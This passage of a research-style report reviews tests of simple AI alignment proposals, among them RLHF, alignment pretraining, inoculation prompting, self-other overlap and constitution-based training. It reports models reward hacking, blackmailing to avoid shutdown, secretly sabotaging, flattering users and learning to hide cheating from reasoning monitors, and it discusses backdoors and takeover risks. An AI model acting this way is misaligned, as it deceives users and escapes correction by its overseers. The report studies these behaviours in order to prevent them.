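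The reward model treats a person's choice as partly random. If clip A scores a and clip B scores b, the chance that the person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b))). That chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 88% when A leads by two. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the choices people made.

A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, and nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip.

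The same project produced an early example of what can go wrong. A simulated robot hand being trained to grasp an object learned instead to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Yudkowsky had objected to Hibbard, in essence, that a machine trained on approval would produce the appearance of success, and this very simple machine did. OpenAI described the problem when it announced the work, and said it had dealt with this case by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

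Others in the field had broader doubts. The illustration in Baumann's 2018 essay was very close to RLHF, so the commenter who questioned whether people could judge an unfamiliar AI was describing a weakness of RLHF. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that a capable enough model would get the best ratings by doing whatever impressed the raters, including deceiving them. The contest on eliciting latent knowledge, run by the organisation Christiano had founded, started from much the same problem.

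None of this slowed the adoption of RLHF. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small language model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT followed in November, and other companies soon used similar methods. Some people in the safety community then complained that RLHF had mostly helped companies sell chatbots. Christiano, who had proposed the method, defended his decision to work on it in a 2023 post.

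Its limits are also well documented. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they pushed a language model towards higher scores from a small reward model, its scores from the large one first rose and then fell. So moderate training on a flawed measure of approval helps, but too much does harm. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users excessively, and said that an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed. LawZero argues that the same pressure to please could produce deception in more capable systems.

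The early objection to RLHF therefore described a real flaw. But it would have been a poor reason to dismiss the method untested, because RLHF turned out to be extremely useful anyway. No one yet knows whether the flaw would be fatal in a system that people could no longer correct.

### Rely on its understanding of what people mean

The fourth idea, more an expectation than a method, is that an AI clever enough to be dangerous should also be clever enough to know what people want, so nobody needs to write their values down. Hibbard was already arguing this in 2012, and by 2023 people could check it against language models.

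Nate Soares used the broom in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* to illustrate how difficult it is to give an AI goals. A broom programmed to maximize the probability that a cauldron is full will keep pouring, because more water always makes success slightly more certain. A chatbot asked to plan the same job will produce a plan that stops once the cauldron is full.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, asked whether this should change the minds of Yudkowsky, Soares and others at their institute. He expected readers to misunderstand him, so he said at the top that he was not claiming the institute thought AIs would fail to understand human values.

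Barnett's claim depends on separating three things: an AI understanding human values internally, people having a usable way to look up how good or bad an outcome is, and an AI caring about human values and acting on them. He agreed that the institute had always expected the first and thought the third was hard. But he remembered its researchers treating the second as a big problem too, and he argued that GPT-4 had largely solved it, since anyone could describe an outcome and get a sensible judgement.

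Many of the replies said that understanding is not the same as caring, a slogan with a decent argument behind it. Training corrects a model that is wrong about what people want, because the model makes bad predictions. It doesn't obviously correct a model that knows what people want but has some other goal, as long as the model behaves well while anyone is checking. Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding people.

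However, Barnett had already conceded both points, so these replies mostly missed his argument. A better reply accepted that human values seemed easier to extract from text than the institute had thought, but estimated that this was less than a fifth of the whole problem. Another commenter noticed that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked, while his critics meant what people would want if they knew more and had thought for much longer, which GPT-4 can't just report.

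On the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 could be faking its good behaviour, but he finds it more plausible that alignment generalises well, as many other properties of these models do. He adds that this doesn't guarantee that smarter systems will be easy to align.

Part of this dispute is about what people believed before 2023, so testing models can't settle it. If the institute's researchers had written down in 2016 which moral questions a language model would still fail to answer in 2023, anyone could have checked the list against GPT-4. Few people on either side had made predictions that specific. The argument was still going in 2025, when Barnett and his co-founders called the pessimists' theory unfalsifiable.

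### Give it a mother's instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most famous people in AI, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI systems "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Hinton thought that trying to stay dominant over much smarter machines would fail. A baby, however, has some control over its more intelligent mother because she cares about it.

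Geoffrey Hinton wanted researchers to work on giving AI nurturing instincts as well as on making it smarter, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. He admitted he didn't know how to do this technically.

Hibbard had used the same comparison 24 years earlier, and his version was in some ways more complete. He specified what the machine would observe, how the observations would become rewards, and why a mother was a better model than an average. The two proposals therefore make a rough natural experiment on how a proposer's fame affects the scrutiny a proposal gets.

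Hinton's fame drew attention to his idea. News outlets covered the talk within days, and Yann LeCun, another well-known AI researcher, responded with guardrails of his own (midian182, *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*). Hinton was still repeating and expanding the idea on Canadian radio in February 2026, and TechCentral.ie (2026) published a critical column about it that April. Hibbard's column got far less coverage.

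It is harder to say whether Hinton's proposal also got more scrutiny. Hibbard had specified his reward, so a critic could object that it would favour drugging people. Hinton hasn't yet said what a developer should train on, so a critic has to invent the missing details or argue about the metaphor.

Hinton likes the fact that "you can't fire your mother", but a mother also overrules her baby all the time, usually for good reasons. If the machine's maternal instinct were slightly wrong, people would be stuck with a powerful guardian they couldn't dismiss. Even if the instinct were right, the machine would look after people's interests rather than do what they asked. That may be a good outcome, but it is not quite what most researchers mean by alignment.

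### Five cases that people remember

| Proposal | First substantial reply | First test | Position in late 2026 | Was the early objection right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward human happiness (Hibbard, 2001) | Yudkowsky, 2002 | A small part, on sketches, by Google researchers in 2018 | Hibbard replaced it in 2012 | Right about the reward, less so about recognising smiles |
| Build tools, not agents (Karnofsky, 2012) | Yudkowsky, 2012 | No clean test, though early chatbots came close | Companies sell agents, and LawZero is developing an alternative | Right about the market, unsettled on safety |
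| Train on approval (Christiano and colleagues, 2017) | From the developers themselves, 2017 | Immediate, by the developers | In wide use, with known faults | Right about the flaw, but the method was still useful |
| Rely on the AI's understanding (Barnett, 2023) | Forum replies, 2023 | GPT-4 already existed | Models usually understand, but people dispute what motivates them | Mostly beside Barnett's point |
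| Maternal instincts (Hinton, 2025) | LeCun, 2025 | Needs a training procedure first | Hinton still promotes it | Too early to say |

How long a proposal waited to be tested seems to have depended more on who had the means to test it than on how critics reacted. Christiano and his colleagues could try their idea at once because they worked at companies with the necessary software and computers. Hibbard couldn't have tested his properly in 2001 even if every reader had liked it. Critics might still have discouraged others from testing it later, and the public exchanges can't rule that out.

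None of the five proposals was clearly rejected by mistake. This is weaker evidence for the filtering reading than it seems, because people remember these proposals for particular reasons. Hibbard's is famous largely because *Magical Categories* used it as a lesson, and dozens of later posts link to that essay. Karnofsky's came from a possible funder, and RLHF is now used in products people use every day.

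Any such list would omit good ideas that were rejected and never tested. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, reviewers using a quick check rejected two of the five that would have worked. If nobody returned to those two, a historian would find three successes and many deserved failures, and might conclude that reviewers never reject a good idea, when in the example they rejected 40% of the good ideas.

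A fairer sample would start with proposals that weren't chosen for their later fame, such as the 61 comments on LessWrong's thread for half-baked ideas. Someone could read them all, record which ones drew a specific objection, and try the untested ideas that need the fewest resources.

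## Experiments on models: do simple methods work when tried?

In 2023 Chris Leong listed recent alignment results that researchers had reached by keeping things simple. Leong thought the results were still very far from what the field needs but had gone further than expected. Three of the tools on the list have now been around long enough to judge.

A linear probe reads a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its answer. It multiplies each one by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score for, say, whether a statement is true. The probe that most impressed Leong, contrast-consistent search, is trained without labels showing which statements are true. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. If p is the score for the statement and q the score for its negation, training minimises (p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)². The first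 term makes the two scores add up to one, and the second stops the probe from scoring everything 0.5.

Truth fits this pattern, but so do many other things. Later in 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind added an irrelevant word, either "banana" or "shed", to the end of each question, and the probe often learned to distinguish the two words. Probes that learn from labelled examples have done better. In 2024 Anthropic found that a very simple one could nearly always detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. However, Anthropic had planted the misbehaviour, and natural misbehaviour may be harder to detect.

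Activation steering adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations to push it towards some concept. It works, but asking the model in the prompt worked better in AxBench, a 2025 comparison by Stanford researchers. Sparse autoencoders did badly in AxBench and in Google DeepMind's comparison with linear probes. They are the most elaborate of the three tools, so their poor results are a small point in favor of simplicity.

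### Text about well-behaved AI

Most recent tests change how developers train a model, which is closer to what people usually mean by a simple proposal.

A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. Post-training then teaches it to behave as an assistant. The pretraining text includes many stories about murderous computers and essays about how AI might deceive its developers. In early 2025 the researcher Alex Turner argued that such text could be self-fulfilling, because a model may learn from it how an AI is supposed to behave. Developers could try removing this text or adding text about AI that behaves well.

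*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested both remedies less than a year later. It compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), that differed only in their training text about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text consisted of artificial documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. Each model was then given 4,174 short scenarios and chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in each. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, before any post-training.

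| What the model read | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Scenarios they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The last column is more informative because its scenarios had no matching documents. Each scenario in the middle column had about 2,800 matching documents about well-behaved AI, so a model could score well there by repeating what it had read. The improvement was just as large in the last column.

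A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the first model's 45% may mean that it had hardly any preference, rather than that it preferred to misbehave. The documents about well-behaved AI clearly gave the last model a preference, at least on multiple-choice questions.

The benefit persisted after post-training. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The prompt, which is close to the proposal to tell the AI to be good, reduced misaligned choices but on its own left many of them.

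The idea can be stated in one sentence, but each full training run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, or roughly $40,000 at $2 an hour. Tice and colleagues also found a much cheaper version, in which they added the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining. This gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they added the documents throughout. Average scores on ability tests fell by two to four percentage points.

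The models were small and could not do long tasks with tools, so these results are weak evidence of how an AI agent would behave. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test on a stronger model, about the size of its o4-mini. Midtraining here means training on extra documents between pretraining and post-training. OpenAI trained one copy of the model on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. It then gave all three its usual reasoning training but no safety training.

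On the original multiple-choice scenarios, the three copies ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on documents about AI behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third. On one test, the better of those two was the copy trained on documents about misbehaving AI. When the copies acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

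Both sets of documents may have helped by making the model more aware of alignment as a topic, regardless of what they said about it. OpenAI called the results preliminary and pointed out that a different mix of documents, or more of them, might work better.

### Two per cent of the examples

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found a more worrying weakness. They invented a job in which the model is a dispatcher who chooses which ship to send on a trade route. A dispatcher could either follow a charter of fair rules or maximise profit. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and then on 8,192 examples of choosing a ship. In every example, following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

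When the researchers tested this model on cases where the motives conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. They then repeated the training after changing the right answer in 164 of the examples (2%) from the ship the charter required to the profitable one. The new model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

This is a bit less surprising given that the other 98% of the examples gave no information about which motive was correct, and all 164 informative examples favoured profit. But real training data also contain a few mistakes that nobody notices, and a method that 164 bad examples can undo would need very clean data.

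The two models gave similar answers to questions about the charter and about whether they preferred rules to profit. A developer who only interviewed them would have missed the change.

The charter had seven rules. When the later examples demonstrated only five of them, the documents raised the large model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%. For a model with 27 billion parameters, compliance rose from 26% to 37%. This is a real benefit, but the method is attractive mainly because it might teach behaviour nobody can demonstrate, and on this evidence it does so unreliably.

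Baines and colleagues also tried a model with 4 billion parameters, and the documents had no effect on its behaviour at any dose they tested. Someone who used only a model of that size to save money would have concluded that the idea doesn't work. Tests on small models are still worth running, but a failure in one is weak evidence about larger models.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting sounds absurd. Suppose a developer has training examples in which a model cheats on programming tasks, and can't easily remove them. The developer puts an instruction to cheat in every example, trains the model on them, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The model then cheats less than it would have if trained on the same examples without the instruction.

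This is probably because training changes a model only where its behaviour differs from the examples. If the instruction already makes the model inclined to cheat, it has less to learn from the examples, and what it does learn is more likely to depend on being told to cheat.

An early version of the idea appeared as a control in a February 2025 experiment on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code that users had not asked for, and the models began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as praising Nazis. Models trained on similar code did not seem to have this problem if the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes.

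Eight months later, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the idea as a way to prevent bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues (2025) published another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* the same month. Wichers and colleagues' main example used programming problems that came with a test the code had to pass. The training answers passed the test by returning the expected value without solving the problem. With two of the four instructions they tried, a model trained entirely on such answers still produced more correct solutions than it had before training.

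The method also worked, to varying degrees, against three other unwanted behaviors: relying on a misleading clue when rating restaurant reviews, agreeing with a user's wrong answers in mathematics, and writing abusive replies. All the models were fairly small. The wording also mattered a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well against agreeing with wrong answers, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

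Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour before training usually protected better against it afterwards, which gives a rule of thumb for choosing the wording. The correlations were between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they checked. In the fifth, none of the instructions affected the model's behaviour before training, so the rule could not help choose between them.

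Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models, but the protection is incomplete. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculated models looked fine on standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training instruction. This happened even with harmless prompts, and with some that meant the opposite of the instruction. The problem was smaller when the model had written its own training examples or when the examples included reasoning, but it did not disappear.

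The same researchers tested an even simpler idea, diluting bad examples with good ones. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when they asked it to format its answers like Python code. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes. That model behaved well when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

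Adding even 10,000 good examples afterwards did not solve the problem either, as prompts that looked like code could still produce misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues still think these methods may be worth using, because they reduce bad behaviour overall. The danger is that a developer who sees a clean result on a standard test will stop looking for misbehaviour.

### Good examples and good reasons

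Anthropic has directly tested "Train it on good examples", one of the three simple proposals at the start of this report. In 2025 its researchers found that models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this.

The researchers first generated scenarios that tempted the model in a similar way to the tests, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which it resisted the temptation. Harmful behaviour on three tests fell from 22% to 15%, which was disappointing given how closely the training examples resembled the tests. If the experiments had ended there, they would have seemed to support the prediction that good examples aren't enough.

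The researchers then had the model write new responses with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics and honesty, which they removed before training. In the new responses, the model made the same choices but was more likely to explain them. With the best version of the instruction, harmful behaviour fell to about 3%.

They got an even better result from conversations in which a user asks the AI for advice about an ethical dilemma. These look quite different from a test in which the AI itself faces the temptation, yet 3 million tokens of such advice (a token is a word or part of one) worked as well as 85 million tokens of the earlier kind, and reduced harmful behaviour to about 1%. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave. Without that step, the rate of harmful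 behaviour was 19%.

Someone who tried only the first version, or left out the rewriting, would have had good reason to give up on the idea. This is the best example so far of why one poor result shouldn't be enough to reject a simple proposal.

Anthropic had trained models on written principles since 2022, when it introduced constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, then learns from the revisions. The newer work adds training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, some of whom set healthy boundaries and handle criticism calmly. In one set of tests, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. When this training was combined with other training, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises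 tasks and a grader rewards good results.

Other researchers have had similar success. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had been trained on earlier. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI rewarded good conduct in realistic scenarios. Behaviour improved on dozens of tests, including in areas the training had not covered.

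A difference in training may explain why these results seem to conflict with OpenAI's disappointing test of documents about well-behaved AI. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training after the documents, while Anthropic followed its documents with more training in good behaviour. Baines and colleagues also found that documents help most when later examples demonstrate the same behaviour. Descriptions and examples may work better together, which would make an experiment on descriptions alone a poor test of the combination.

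Kutasov and colleagues were testing their own company's models, mostly on scenarios its researchers had written, and they say the methods are only part of a solution. They also describe a fix that was too narrow. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than later models trained without such scenarios.

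Even the later models misbehaved in some situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from several companies in a new fictional situation, where a research team orders the AI to run an experiment it has already objected to on ethical grounds. Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 0% on Anthropic's earlier tests, interfered without permission in 8 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of 20.

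The researchers had adjusted this scenario, using those two models, until it produced interesting failures. The rates therefore don't show how often either model would misbehave in ordinary use, but they do show that a model with a perfect score on one set of tests can still fail in a different way.

### Making self and other look alike

AE Studio's self-other overlap is a more psychological approach. The company publicly described the idea in mid-2024, reasoning that it would be harder for an AI to deceive other people if it represented them much as it represents itself. It published the language-model tests that December in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024).

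The researchers ran a model on pairs of nearly identical sentences, one about the model itself and the other about someone else. They measured how much the model's activations differed between the two sentences and adjusted the model to reduce that difference. Doing this five times for each of three models took only about 65 minutes in total.

In the main test, a burglar called Bob asks the model which of two rooms to go to. One room contains something valuable and the other something cheap, and the model counts as deceptive if it sends Bob to the cheap item. Deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2% in the smallest model, which has 7 billion parameters. In the other two, with 27 billion and 78 billion, they fell from 100% to 9.3% and 2.7%, respectively.

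These are large effects for an hour's work. But many people would want an AI to lie to a burglar, and the test counts helping him as success. The training sentences also resembled the test, so the models may have learned to answer one type of question about rooms as if they were choosing for themselves, which would be a much narrower change than becoming honest.

Another objection is that a useful assistant has to distinguish itself from other people, for example to remember that it has read a file the user hasn't seen. Training that removes this distinction altogether makes the assistant less competent, but if training preserves it wherever it is useful, a capable model might also keep it for deception, which is useful for many goals. A fairer test would apply the training to a model that has learned to deceive in order to finish a long task, then check whether the model stays honest after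 more reinforcement learning on tasks that reward lying.

Self-other overlap was tested on language models after about five months, inoculation prompting after about eight months, and Turner's suggestion after less than a year, whereas Hibbard's proposal got even a partial test only after 17 years. Much of this improvement must come from having language models to experiment on, but it also helped that the people who proposed or developed the recent ideas worked in the field. These short waits are therefore weak evidence of what happens when an outsider suggests something similar.

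### Penalties that teach concealment

Punishing an AI for planning to cheat is an equally simple idea, and it can backfire. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out what the model is doing. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model often kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed the plans, so the penalty would have seemed to work to anyone who checked only the reasoning.

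A developer who counted only open admissions would have thought the penalty was working. The researchers recommended against strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning. The result is a good example of a simple method that makes a problem harder to see. It doesn't show that all penalties fail, since this one depended on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

Rewards can also teach a model to please people instead of telling them the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants from several companies and found that all of them tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Human ratings probably contributed, because people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one.

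This result counts against the proposal to reward good behaviour, and it fits Yudkowsky's old objection to Hibbard's machine. But Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good conduct and saw broad improvements, so reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. The outcome may depend on what developers reward and how often the model could score higher by fooling the grader.

### The easy version of the problem

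Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tries to find flaws in its alignment methods, thinks that most current models are pretty well aligned, but this doesn't reassure him much. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he wrote in November 2025, argues that researchers have so far met only the easy version of the problem.

Part of the problem is supervising systems that are smarter than their supervisors. When a person can spot a model's mistake by reading a record of what it did, developers can fix the mistake and check again. Hubinger thought people could still spot mistakes this way in the models of late 2025. Once a model's work is too complicated for people to judge, developers no longer have a reliable answer to train it towards.

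Something similar applies to a model's motives. In experiments, models have blackmailed people and pretended to be aligned, but they usually wrote down their reasons, and researchers could invent situations that exposed their motives. Hubinger expects more capable models to hide bad motives better. He also worries that training will start to favour the character of a superintelligent schemer. Training is unlikely to select that role while models are too weak to play it well, but a stronger model could do so.

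He worries most about training on long tasks, such as running a business for years. To do well at these, a model has to acquire resources and protect its position. If it also develops long-term goals of its own, it has a reason to fake good behaviour so that nobody changes those goals. Training that rewards only results would then no longer correct them.

At the beginning of 2024, Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe at 5–10% from pretraining alone, 10–15% from selecting bad characters, and 20–25% from training on long tasks. By late 2025 he had lowered the first figure to 1–5%. If the three risks are independent and the other two figures stayed the same, his total fell only from about 32–43% to 29–39%. Two years of mostly encouraging results barely changed the total because they concerned pretraining, the risk he had rated lowest.

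Adrià Garriga-Alonso, another alignment researcher, replied that alignment was much easier than expected. He argued that developers can fail many times and learn from it, because each new model is only slightly more capable than the last. An aligned model can help people supervise its successor, which can then help supervise the next. He also thought that training on written principles had worked remarkably well for an idea that had first sounded crazy to him. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he quit his job in AI safety that December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

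Hubinger agreed that the main hope was to have each model help with the next, but said that Anthropic still relied heavily on people to catch problems. He also worried that a misaligned model could secretly align its successor to itself, even if it wasn't powerful enough to take over the world. He added that the gap between one model and the next was growing. Another commenter disputed this, saying that the gap had stayed about the same on some common measures.

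Readers on the forum gave Garriga-Alonso, the optimist, a mixed reception. His long comment had only two points after 19 votes when one reader complained that people were voting it down out of attachment to their ideas about AI risk. Another reader said two points seemed about right because the comment was tiring to engage with. Hubinger called the comment great and answered it in detail. Garriga-Alonso thought LessWrong had been extremely kind and that any other forum would have been harsher.

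Hubinger had said that he might trust Claude 3 Opus over a typical person if both could develop their values through long reflection. A different critic rejected even this mild optimism, replying that Anthropic was no more than a millionth of the way to giving Claude humane preferences. When asked why, the critic gave a short general reason and recommended further reading. Optimists complain about this kind of quick dismissal, though here its target was a senior researcher at a leading company.

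Other experienced researchers fall between these positions. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Transformer that basic methods for supervising stronger models had worked better than he expected, but that many things would start to break once models far exceeded human ability. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Hubinger that the field was still working "on easy mode".

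Models have become much more capable since late 2025, and some of their misbehaviour now happens outside simulations. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes this incident and another partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems, one of which is motivated reasoning.

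In the study by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini hid its sabotage from the fictional team, but the sabotage still seems relatively easy to detect. In the clearest case, Gemini's written reasoning included a plan to "intervene subtly", and the model confessed when the project leader asked direct questions. OpenAI's experiment with the penalty suggests that developers can't rely on such openness, because training can remove it.

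### Results that would favour each side

The most useful experiments would measure how often a simple method produces a model that looks aligned but isn't. Garriga-Alonso's case for optimism assumes developers will keep finding and fixing failures, while Hubinger worries about failures nobody finds. Both sides expect visible misbehaviour, so more examples of it won't settle this dispute.

Researchers could do this by planting a hidden goal in a strong model and training it to pass the usual tests. A second team, without knowing the goal, would apply a simple method such as training on good reasons. The first team would check whether the goal was gone or the model had only become better at hiding it. If the method removed planted goals from several increasingly capable models, even after long reinforcement learning, that would be strong evidence for the optimists. If it worked on weaker models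 but made stronger ones better at hiding their goals, Hubinger would have the better case.

Planted goals may be easier to remove than ones that develop naturally, so researchers would also need to test the same method on ordinary models of different sizes. There is little evidence on this so far. The documents about the charter helped the 110-billion-parameter model more than the 27-billion-parameter one, which is mildly encouraging, but the two models came from different developers. A better comparison would use models of several sizes from one family, add a few conflicting examples to the training data, and use tests written by people outside the company.

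The tests would also have to be much larger. If a model behaves well in all of 20 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. After 3,000 clean runs the limit is about 0.1%, which is still a lot for a system that makes millions of decisions a day. That limit holds only if the model doesn't recognise the test, which gets harder to guarantee as models improve.

AI companies could provide another kind of evidence without running new experiments. Whenever they find a misaligned behaviour in a model, they could publish how long people had been using the model before anyone noticed. If that delay shrinks as models improve, developers are probably learning from their mistakes, as Garriga-Alonso expects. If it grows, the period when alignment is easy may be ending.
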